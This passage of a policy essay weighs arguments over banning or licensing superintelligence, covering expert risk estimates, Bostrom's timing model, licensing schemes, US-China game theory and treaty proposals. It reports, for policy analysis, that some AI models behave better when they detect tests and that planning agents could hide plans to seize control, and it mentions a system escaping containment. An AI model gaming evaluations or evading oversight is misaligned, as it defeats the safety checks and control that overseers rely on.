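Brennan would give more power to those who know more, but well-informed people disagree widely about AI risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the typical AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects put it at about 0.4%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

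Narayanan and Kapoor explain that more expertise has not helped because AI risk offers neither past cases nor a precise model. A car insurer, by contrast, can estimate risks from past accidents, and a poker player can work them out from the rules. They therefore regard the published probabilities, which often differ by orders of magnitude, as personal judgements. They also doubt that evidence will ever resolve the disagreement between the two camps, which is hard to reconcile with their hope that research could show whether the danger is real.

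This weakens the case for taking the decision away from voters, though it doesn't show that they are competent. Part of the decision is not technical, since someone who knew the exact risk would still have to judge whether a cure for dementia was worth it. Brennan's argument is also less useful to AI companies than it looks, because an electorate too ignorant to forbid superintelligence is also too ignorant to permit it. If voters and their elected legislators took no part in the decision, the companies would make it.

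### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most careful account of what people might lose under a ban. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about the dangers of superintelligence, but he now stresses that the world without it is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Other writers have compared building one to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

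He counts only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence is built successfully, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it immediately kills everybody is *x*, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

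These figures compare launching at once with never launching, whereas a moratorium only postpones the choice. A rough calculation shows what a year's delay would have to achieve. About 60 million people die each year, some 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. On the strong assumption that AI would have ended all those deaths, a year's delay costs 60 million lives. It saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of universal death by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.25%. The less AI would have done for the dying, the less the delay has to achieve:

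| Share of deaths that AI would end | Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.075 points |

The top row is hard to believe. Many people die today of illnesses that have cheap treatments, because they are poor or live far from a clinic, and new discoveries would not automatically reach them. Ordinary medicine would also find some of the cures during the delay. But even the bottom row is a serious loss if nobody uses the year to make AI safer.

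Bostrom's fuller model works out how long to wait when safety research steadily reduces the risk. Call the yearly death rate before launch *m*₀, the rate after a successful launch *m*₁, and the rate at which the risk declines *r*. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which give the following waiting times:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
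|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the model, launching immediately is best when research makes little progress, because people would die during a delay that added hardly any safety. Faster progress justifies waiting, but usually for only a few years.

The model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is more than three times the real figure of 0.75%. Bostrom chose it because it gives people an average of 40 years to live, but in reality most of them will die towards the end of that period. With the real rate in the formula and a 10% yearly cut in the risk, the level of risk at which to launch drops from 19% to about 6%. Somebody who thought the risk was 10% today should then wait between four and five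 years, whereas under Bostrom's figures they should launch immediately.

Bostrom himself favours a pause, but he would move quickly until a system is ready and then hold it back for some months or a few years, because researchers learn most from studying the actual machine. Both bills would forbid anyone to reach that stage. He also thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if pragmatic officials arrange it. That warning applies directly to a popular veto. However, a late pause is safe only if the developers can contain a finished superintelligence while they study it, and OpenAI could not contain much weaker models in July 2026.

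Others object to what Bostrom leaves out. On the web forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a sum of life-years misses this. Someone replied in the paper's defence that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an early launch. That may balance the concern for children, but it hardly balances the wish for humanity to survive. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy and leaves future generations for later work.

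Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps those who think the public may refuse. A competent patient can decline an operation that would probably prolong her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway commits an assault. So even if Bostrom's sums are right, they imply only that a ban would be unwise. The comparison is imperfect, because a majority that refuses also refuses on behalf of people who would have accepted. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. They would lose the most from a ban, and they might well be outvoted.

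### Power and resilience

Some opponents of a ban fear the powers needed to enforce it more than they fear the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case against what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI. Such policies include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The knowledge needed to build advanced AI is already widespread and training gets cheaper every year, so they expect enforcement to require increasingly draconian measures, including surveillance of more and more computers. If only a few companies may supply AI, a flaw in one model will affect everyone who depends on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

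Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security would push AI research into the armed forces, where the public has less oversight. An international ban strict enough to work might eventually lead to a totalitarian system of control. Voters who banned superintelligence to avoid a ruler they could not remove might end up with one anyway. On this reading, the objection is that such a ban would be unwise and also beyond the majority's authority, since a majority has no more right than a company to take away later voters' freedom.

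Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, by which they mean preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, companies responded by paying outsiders to report security holes, testing their software automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Similarly, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, which would hinder bioterrorists whether or not they used AI. Such measures are useful even if fears about AI turn out to be wrong. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected these measures, partly because they require many agencies to cooperate.

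That essay also argues that a government's intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. A ban on superintelligence acts on anticipated harm. Whether it restricts people who are not directly responsible depends on the danger, because a company is more responsible when its own system escapes than when a customer misuses its chatbot. But a ban that an elected legislature has debated and passed does not bypass the normal processes of government, so it is less extraordinary than an emergency order with the same content.

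The warning about monopoly applies most to bans that still let a few licensed firms or the army build superintelligence, because these concentrate power. A ban that covers everyone, including the state, as ControlAI's draft does, gives nobody a monopoly, although the state still gains new powers of inspection.

Resilience also cannot fully replace a ban, because a society can recover only from a disaster that leaves it intact. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making AI widely available, which they favour as a defence against monopoly, could unleash a superintelligence if they are wrong about the technology. They rely on companies to notice bad behaviour in low-stakes settings before trusting a system with anything important. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test that was supposed to be low-stakes. The damage was limited and OpenAI learned from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would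 predict, but only because the models were not capable of much worse.

### The administration's objection

Donald Trump's administration opposes binding limits mainly because it wants the United States to lead the world in AI. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump links this leadership to national security, prosperity and "dominance across many domains". He accuses his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry".

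Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is more concerned with danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump writes that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit to develop or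 publish one.

This is an argument that a ban would be unwise. The clause about licences stops officials from reading into that section a power that Trump did not intend to give them. It does not state that the public or Congress lacks the right to impose limits, and an executive order could not take that right away. Trump could veto a bill, but the Constitution gives him that power as part of the ordinary lawmaking process.

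Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticised AI companies, wants much more regulation than Trump does and still opposes the American bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and predicts that it would leave the United States behind. He also thinks the bill pays too much attention to hypothetical dangers and too little to existing ones. (He was writing on 3 September, when Sanders and Casar announced the bill, which probably explains the date that MeriTalk gives for its introduction.)

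Marcus could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, so he does not deny that the public may stop the companies. He objects to a prohibition that only another act of Congress could lift. He prefers a formula from Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more capable and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This would give companies a standard to meet and a reason to do the safety research.

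## The case for licences and expert judgement instead of a ban

Aguirre's formula amounts to a licence. Supporters of licensing agree with the bans' sponsors that companies should not decide alone what is safe. But they would rather have qualified people examine each project than forbid a whole class of machines before anyone has seen one. A ban treats a careful project and a reckless one alike if both aim at the same capability.

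### What the government and the companies propose

The British government declined to back Sobel's bill and has offered supervision instead. On 30 November 2026, Burnham described his four guardrails (human control, openness, independent checks and public benefit) to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to 10 Downing Street, human control means people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, and openness includes reporting incidents quickly. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed international standards.

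Burnham is asking the companies to cooperate, and nobody would yet need a licence to build anything. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the institute is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warns that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A minister given that advice may well prefer rules he can adjust.

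In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed binding rules that would let the government block a release if independent tests found unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework would apply only to very large models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

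By September Amodei also wanted companies to slow down. The Hugging Face incident had alarmed him, as had AI's growing role in building its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He would let training continue, but wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do, and confirm that it has spent enough time on safety.

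Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes further powers for the state. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that officials could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions. There would also be a waiting period before anyone could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) puts the wait at about 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, expects great benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

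OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports among the company's requests, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. The company did not endorse any particular federal bill (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders came closer to a licence in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's sequel, where they wrote that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

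Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, so they had an interest in rules they could satisfy. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, had warned that a federal standard written by industry could legitimise what companies already do. They recall that when campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, Washington state, with Microsoft's support, passed a weaker law that made audits optional. The warning is fair, but Amodei's latest proposals are much stronger than the disclosure rules Brennan and her colleagues were criticising, and he wants states to remain free to go further than federal law.

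### From application to appeal

Few of these proposals describe a complete licensing scheme. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi discusses one that comes close, a model American law from 2024 with permits, risk classes and a new federal agency to administer them. Any such scheme has to settle five matters.

A licensing scheme must first establish when a company has to apply. A licence to release a model would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. Applying before training would be early enough, but the regulator would then have only a plan to examine. A serious scheme would therefore need separate permits to train a model, to use it inside the company and to release it. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks at the same three points.

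The applicant then submits evidence of safety, such as test results, an account of the training and proof that the model would be hard to steal. An independent assessor has to check this evidence. Under *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), an American bill, the government would license the assessors rather than the models, and the assessors would judge whether a large developer's safety framework was adequate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks who would decide whether such reports were good enough, and doubts that any required format would be hard for a determined company to game.

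The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be. American drug regulation shows its importance. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s only by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress reversed the rule, barring the sale of any new drug until the agency had approved it.

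Amodei's waiting period resembles the 1938 law, since the developer may proceed when it ends unless an official intervenes. His comparison with aircraft implies something stricter, because a manufacturer must show that a new airliner meets the safety rules before it can carry passengers. He comes closer to that standard elsewhere in the sequel. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), he would have the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

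The law must set out in advance the grounds for refusing a licence. Amodei's June proposal limits them to the four dangers the tests cover and asks for protection against political favouritism. The Frontier Act's emergency powers would apply only above a threshold of harm, which *Congress moves at tech pace* gives as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. A company refused a licence could normally improve its project and apply again.

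An applicant that is refused a licence could appeal to a tribunal or a court. Judges usually ask whether the regulator followed the law and considered the evidence, and leave the science to the regulator. The people who would bear the risk also need a way to challenge an approval. American law lets people request a hearing before a nuclear power station is licensed if the station may affect their interests. An AI regulator would have to decide whom to hear when the risk falls on everybody.

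### What a test can prove

All of this assumes that an applicant can produce good evidence. For an ordinary machine, statisticians can calculate how much testing is enough. If the machine passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, one of the limits that Hansson mentions, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Software developers can automate that many tests.

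The calculation fails if the machine can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises a share *q* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. The regulator learns only from the rest, so the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/((1 − *q*)*n*). The developer then needs three million tests if the machine recognises 90% of them, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

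In "Regulating advanced artificial agents" (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell raise the strongest technical objection to licensing. They discuss long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. Many such agents learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable one could work out that the surest way to keep earning reward is to take control of its source and prevent people from interfering. It would then have a reason to hide this plan from anyone who might switch it off.

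If testers give the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, the test is dangerous. If they don't, the agent may notice, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that governments should not permit anyone to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They propose identifying these agents partly by the resources needed to train them.

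Evidence since 2025 makes the worry more concrete. Developers and outside evaluators have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they think someone is testing them. OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This does not show that current models are waiting for a chance to misbehave. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes today's misaligned models as "loud", because they cheat and don't hide it well, so tests still catch much of it.

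Supporters of licensing can also look for evidence beyond tests of the finished model. Amodei's embedded evaluators would watch the training process, and researchers are learning to examine the calculations inside a model for signs of deception. These methods could in principle answer the objection from Cohen and his co-authors, but nobody can yet use them to certify that an agent much cleverer than its examiners is safe. According to thezvi, the companies have also not given evaluators the full access they promised. The objection is much weaker for systems that do not plan far ahead, and regulators could go on licensing those.

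### A licence that nobody can get

If the objection is right and the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application to build a capable long-term planning agent. The licensing scheme would then work as a ban.

A licensing condition can prevent construction without an outright ban. Since 1976, California law has barred the state's energy commission from approving a new nuclear power station until the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The commission has never found that this condition has been met, and no company has built a new station under the law.

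So a strict licence and a ban can have the same effect on builders for decades. They differ in who can change the result, while weaker schemes also differ in what happens if nobody acts:

| Rule | If officials do nothing | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nobody may build the system | The legislature |
| Licence | Nobody may build the system | The regulator, for each project |
| Power to block | The developer may go ahead | The regulator, for each project |
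| Voluntary testing | The developer may go ahead | The developer |

The best practical argument for licensing is that a regulator can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature can. But a company can also win over a regulator more easily, for the same reason: it may need to persuade only a few officials, some of whom may hope to work for it later. If developers may proceed unless the regulator objects, underfunding is a further danger, because any application the regulator has no time to read is approved automatically.

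### Guardians of the bomb

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy Versus Guardianship* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined how control of American nuclear strategy passed to a small group of officials and advisers. Voters had never decided to give it up. The weapons began as a wartime secret, and the subject was so technical that few citizens or members of Congress knew enough to challenge the people in charge. This small group therefore made the most important decisions a government could make. Dahl compared this to guardianship, Plato's proposal that those with the best knowledge should rule.

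He granted that the specialists knew far more than the public about warheads and missiles. But to deserve the power of guardians, they would also have to know better than other people which ends are worth pursuing, and be relied on to pursue them. Technical training doesn't give them that knowledge or make them reliable in that way. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but has no special authority on whether a government may threaten to kill them, or how much risk of war it should accept to deter an attack. Specialists may even be worse at such judgements, since each knows only part of the problem.

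An AI licensing board would have to make the same kind of judgement whenever it weighed a risk of catastrophe against a possible cure. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept that such judgements are not purely technical, since they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Defenders of licensing can reply that a board does not amount to rule by guardians if the legislature sets its standards and can take its powers back. Dahl accepted this. A democracy can delegate decisions much as a patient can follow a doctor's advice without giving up the right to refuse treatment. But if the board made a mistake about superintelligence, the legislature might have no chance to correct it.

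Dahl did not want voters to settle every technical detail. He proposed using new communications technology to help create a representative, well-informed body of citizens. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he suggested choosing about a thousand people at random to study one issue for perhaps a year, with experts to advise them, and then publish their conclusions. This group would advise the legislature, not replace it.

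British law on human embryos already divides decisions between elected representatives and experts. In 1990 Parliament banned researchers from keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and set up an authority to license each research project within that limit. The chair and at least half of the authority's members must come from outside medicine and embryo research. A law on AI could similarly forbid superintelligence and leave a regulator to license less dangerous systems. Amodei accepts that the most powerful AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and may then need stricter rules than he proposed in June. Dahl's reasoning implies that experts alone should not decide when AI has reached that point.

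## The case that no single nation may decide

Saying that the people should decide leaves open which people. Americans are about 4% of humanity and the British less than 1%, yet a superintelligence built in either country could put everyone at risk. Before a group can vote on anything, somebody has to settle who belongs to it, which democratic theorists call the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle this, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. In practice, wars and treaties have drawn the borders, and each state lets its own citizens vote. This is convenient, but it gives foreigners no reason to accept a result that endangers them.

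### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, wherever they live. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this principle would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually every decision.

Goodin first points out that nobody can tell whom a decision affects until they know what the decision is. Suppose that Congress votes on whether to permit superintelligence. A yes vote would expose Nigerians to the risk, but a no vote would leave their lives as they were, so on a narrow reading it would not affect them. Their right to vote would then depend on the result of the vote. Goodin therefore proposes to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But a dollar or an hour spent on one project could have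 gone to any other, so almost any decision could affect almost anybody. He concludes that, ideally, people everywhere should be able to vote on almost any decision made anywhere. He admits that this is impractical and asks which workable arrangements would come closest.

The Finnish philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks Goodin reads the principle correctly, but that this reading makes it useless for its original purpose of deciding where to draw boundaries, since there should ideally be none. The principle does not even favour the largest workable group, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against a national one.

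Lagerspetz also objects that it can be unfair to include too many people. If a decision affects only a thousand people and a million others may vote on it, the thousand no longer govern themselves. Goodin expects the million to vote at random and cancel each other out, but Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices. He further objects that people's stakes differ, so a principle based on interests seems to support unequal votes, such as those in Swedish and Finnish local elections that once gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes according to the tax he paid. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, accept a version of this conclusion and argue that a vote should count for more the more a decision affects the voter. Lagerspetz would rather give up the principle than political equality. In his view, being affected usually gives people a right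 to be heard but not an equal vote.

These objections are weaker than usual when the decision is about superintelligence. A risk of human extinction affects everyone, so people with no stake in the decision could not outvote the rest. The stakes are also closer to equal than in most decisions, because everyone could lose their life, although the old and the ill have more to gain. Lagerspetz says that even keen supporters of a world government would give it only a handful of global issues. Superintelligence would surely be one of them. Even the modest right to be heard that he describes implies that a country should listen to people abroad before it builds a superintelligence.

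A ban affects foreigners too. An American ban by itself leaves every other country free to build the agents, but its sponsors want it to spread, partly through export controls. If they succeed, a family in Malawi might never get a malaria cure for which it would gladly have accepted some risk. Lagerspetz holds that only harms can give people a right to take part in a decision, and it is debatable whether someone who never receives a cure has been harmed.

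Still, foreigners are in much the same position as an outvoted minority at home: they lose less when a country forbids the agents than when it permits them. The boundary problem is therefore a stronger objection to permitting them than to banning them. It is an objection to a ban mainly when one country forces the ban on others, through sanctions or worse, because those others are then under a rule they had no part in making.

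### Two countries and a race

A ban that wrongs no foreigner could still be useless, or worse, if a less careful country builds the agent anyway. The best-known treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts much of this objection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

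The strength of the objection depends on what each country would do if it could trust the other. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that two countries, A and B, each choose whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other loses 5. If both build, each gets 2, because either might win. If either country builds, there is also some chance of a catastrophe in which each loses a further 100 points.

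If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, building lowers each country's score by an average of 1 point. The table gives A's points first and B's second.

| Risk of 1% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −6, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −6 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and only 4 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and −6 by holding back. So A should build no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both build and get 1 point each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because each would gain by building even if it expected the other to keep a promise to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the players can escape it only through outside enforcement or a change in the rewards.

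Now let the risk be 10%, and leave everything else as it was.

| Risk of 10% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −15, 0 |
| **A builds** | 0, −15 | −8, −8 |

If B builds, A still does better by building. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and nothing by building, so neither country has a reason to cheat once it trusts the other to hold back. This is an assurance game. With these numbers, the game changes at a risk of 6%, where building alone is worth the same as mutual restraint.

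If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* − 15(1 − *p*) to A and building is worth −8(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 7/11, or about 64%. A would need less trust in B if the danger were greater. At a risk of 20%, the top of Geoffrey Hinton's range, A would need to be only 33% confident that B will hold back.

Those who make the objection usually add that the rival is more reckless. Suppose A's superintelligence would carry a 10% risk and B's 20%, and that each is equally likely to win a race. A then needs to be 75% sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. This is a real point in favour of building, but it assumes that A stays careful while racing, and a developer who wants to finish first has an obvious reason to skimp on safety. If the race pushed A's risk up to 20% as well, the required confidence would fall back to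 64%.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Companies in both countries are building ever more capable AI, but this doesn't show which of the two tables describes their situation, because countries that distrust each other would build in either case. Better evidence would be what each government would do if it believed the other had stopped.

Trump mostly talks as if it were best to build first, whatever China does. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is his name for AI). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he also said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

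Chinese statements are more favourable to cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July. According to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as saying that in Shenzhen Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

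None of these statements includes an offer to give up superintelligence. Xi also gives up little by making them, since a country that is behind benefits if the country ahead slows down. Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported their view that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared losing the race.

The most concrete result so far is the dialogue the two governments announced after that summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue", but both describe the same plan to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*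 that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said the talks should also help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition". He is probably right, since neither country falls behind in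 AI by keeping a person in charge of a missile. The agreement is therefore limited evidence that the two countries would accept a rule that did slow them down.

So both governments act as if the risk were low, or as if they could not trust each other, and their public statements don't make clear which. Their behaviour also can't show how high the risk really is. If it is high enough to make mutual restraint the best outcome, leaders who think otherwise are mistaken about the game they are playing, and better evidence could change their minds. Scher and his co-authors are counting on this, and they accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

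Some developers already talk as if they were in an assurance game, where the obstacle is trust. In a House of Lords debate in January on an international moratorium, Lord Hunt said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it (Hansard, 2026). But Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president, and Lord Tarassenko thought that nobody could enforce one.

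### What a treaty would require

The institute's draft agreement is the most detailed attempt to create the missing trust. It appeared in November 2025, and Scher and his co-authors presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful states.

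The central rule is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

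To make cheating hard, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's leading H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft also restricts research, its most controversial part, because a limit on computing alone would slowly stop working. Each year, better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to about a third. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and anybody could do it without approval. Scher and his co-authors dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They hope the rules can be narrow, and think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work.

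The halt might last for decades. The suggested conditions for ending it include years of successful research on how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, expert agreement that the methods work, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. They do not include public consent, which the Statement on Superintelligence demands alongside proof of safety. Scher and his co-authors concede that the agreement would mean giving up benefits and the United States' lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and creating tools that an authoritarian government could misuse. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, and propose starting with small steps such as sharing information.

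European politicians have asked for an agreement without saying much about its contents. On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in the European Union's institutions and democratic processes. The Brussels Times reports that it calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes that the resolution is not binding, and the call is a small part of a text about other things. Still, the call reflects a wider mood. Joana Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026) describes an October debate in which several members compared AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons and one insisted on talking to China. At a meeting of EU ministers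 on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

### Who would be left out

Non-proliferation is an awkward model for anyone who thinks everybody at risk should have a say. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five states to keep their arsenals, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could have joined only by giving up the bomb. After India tested again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". The five had promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, including the special status of the five.

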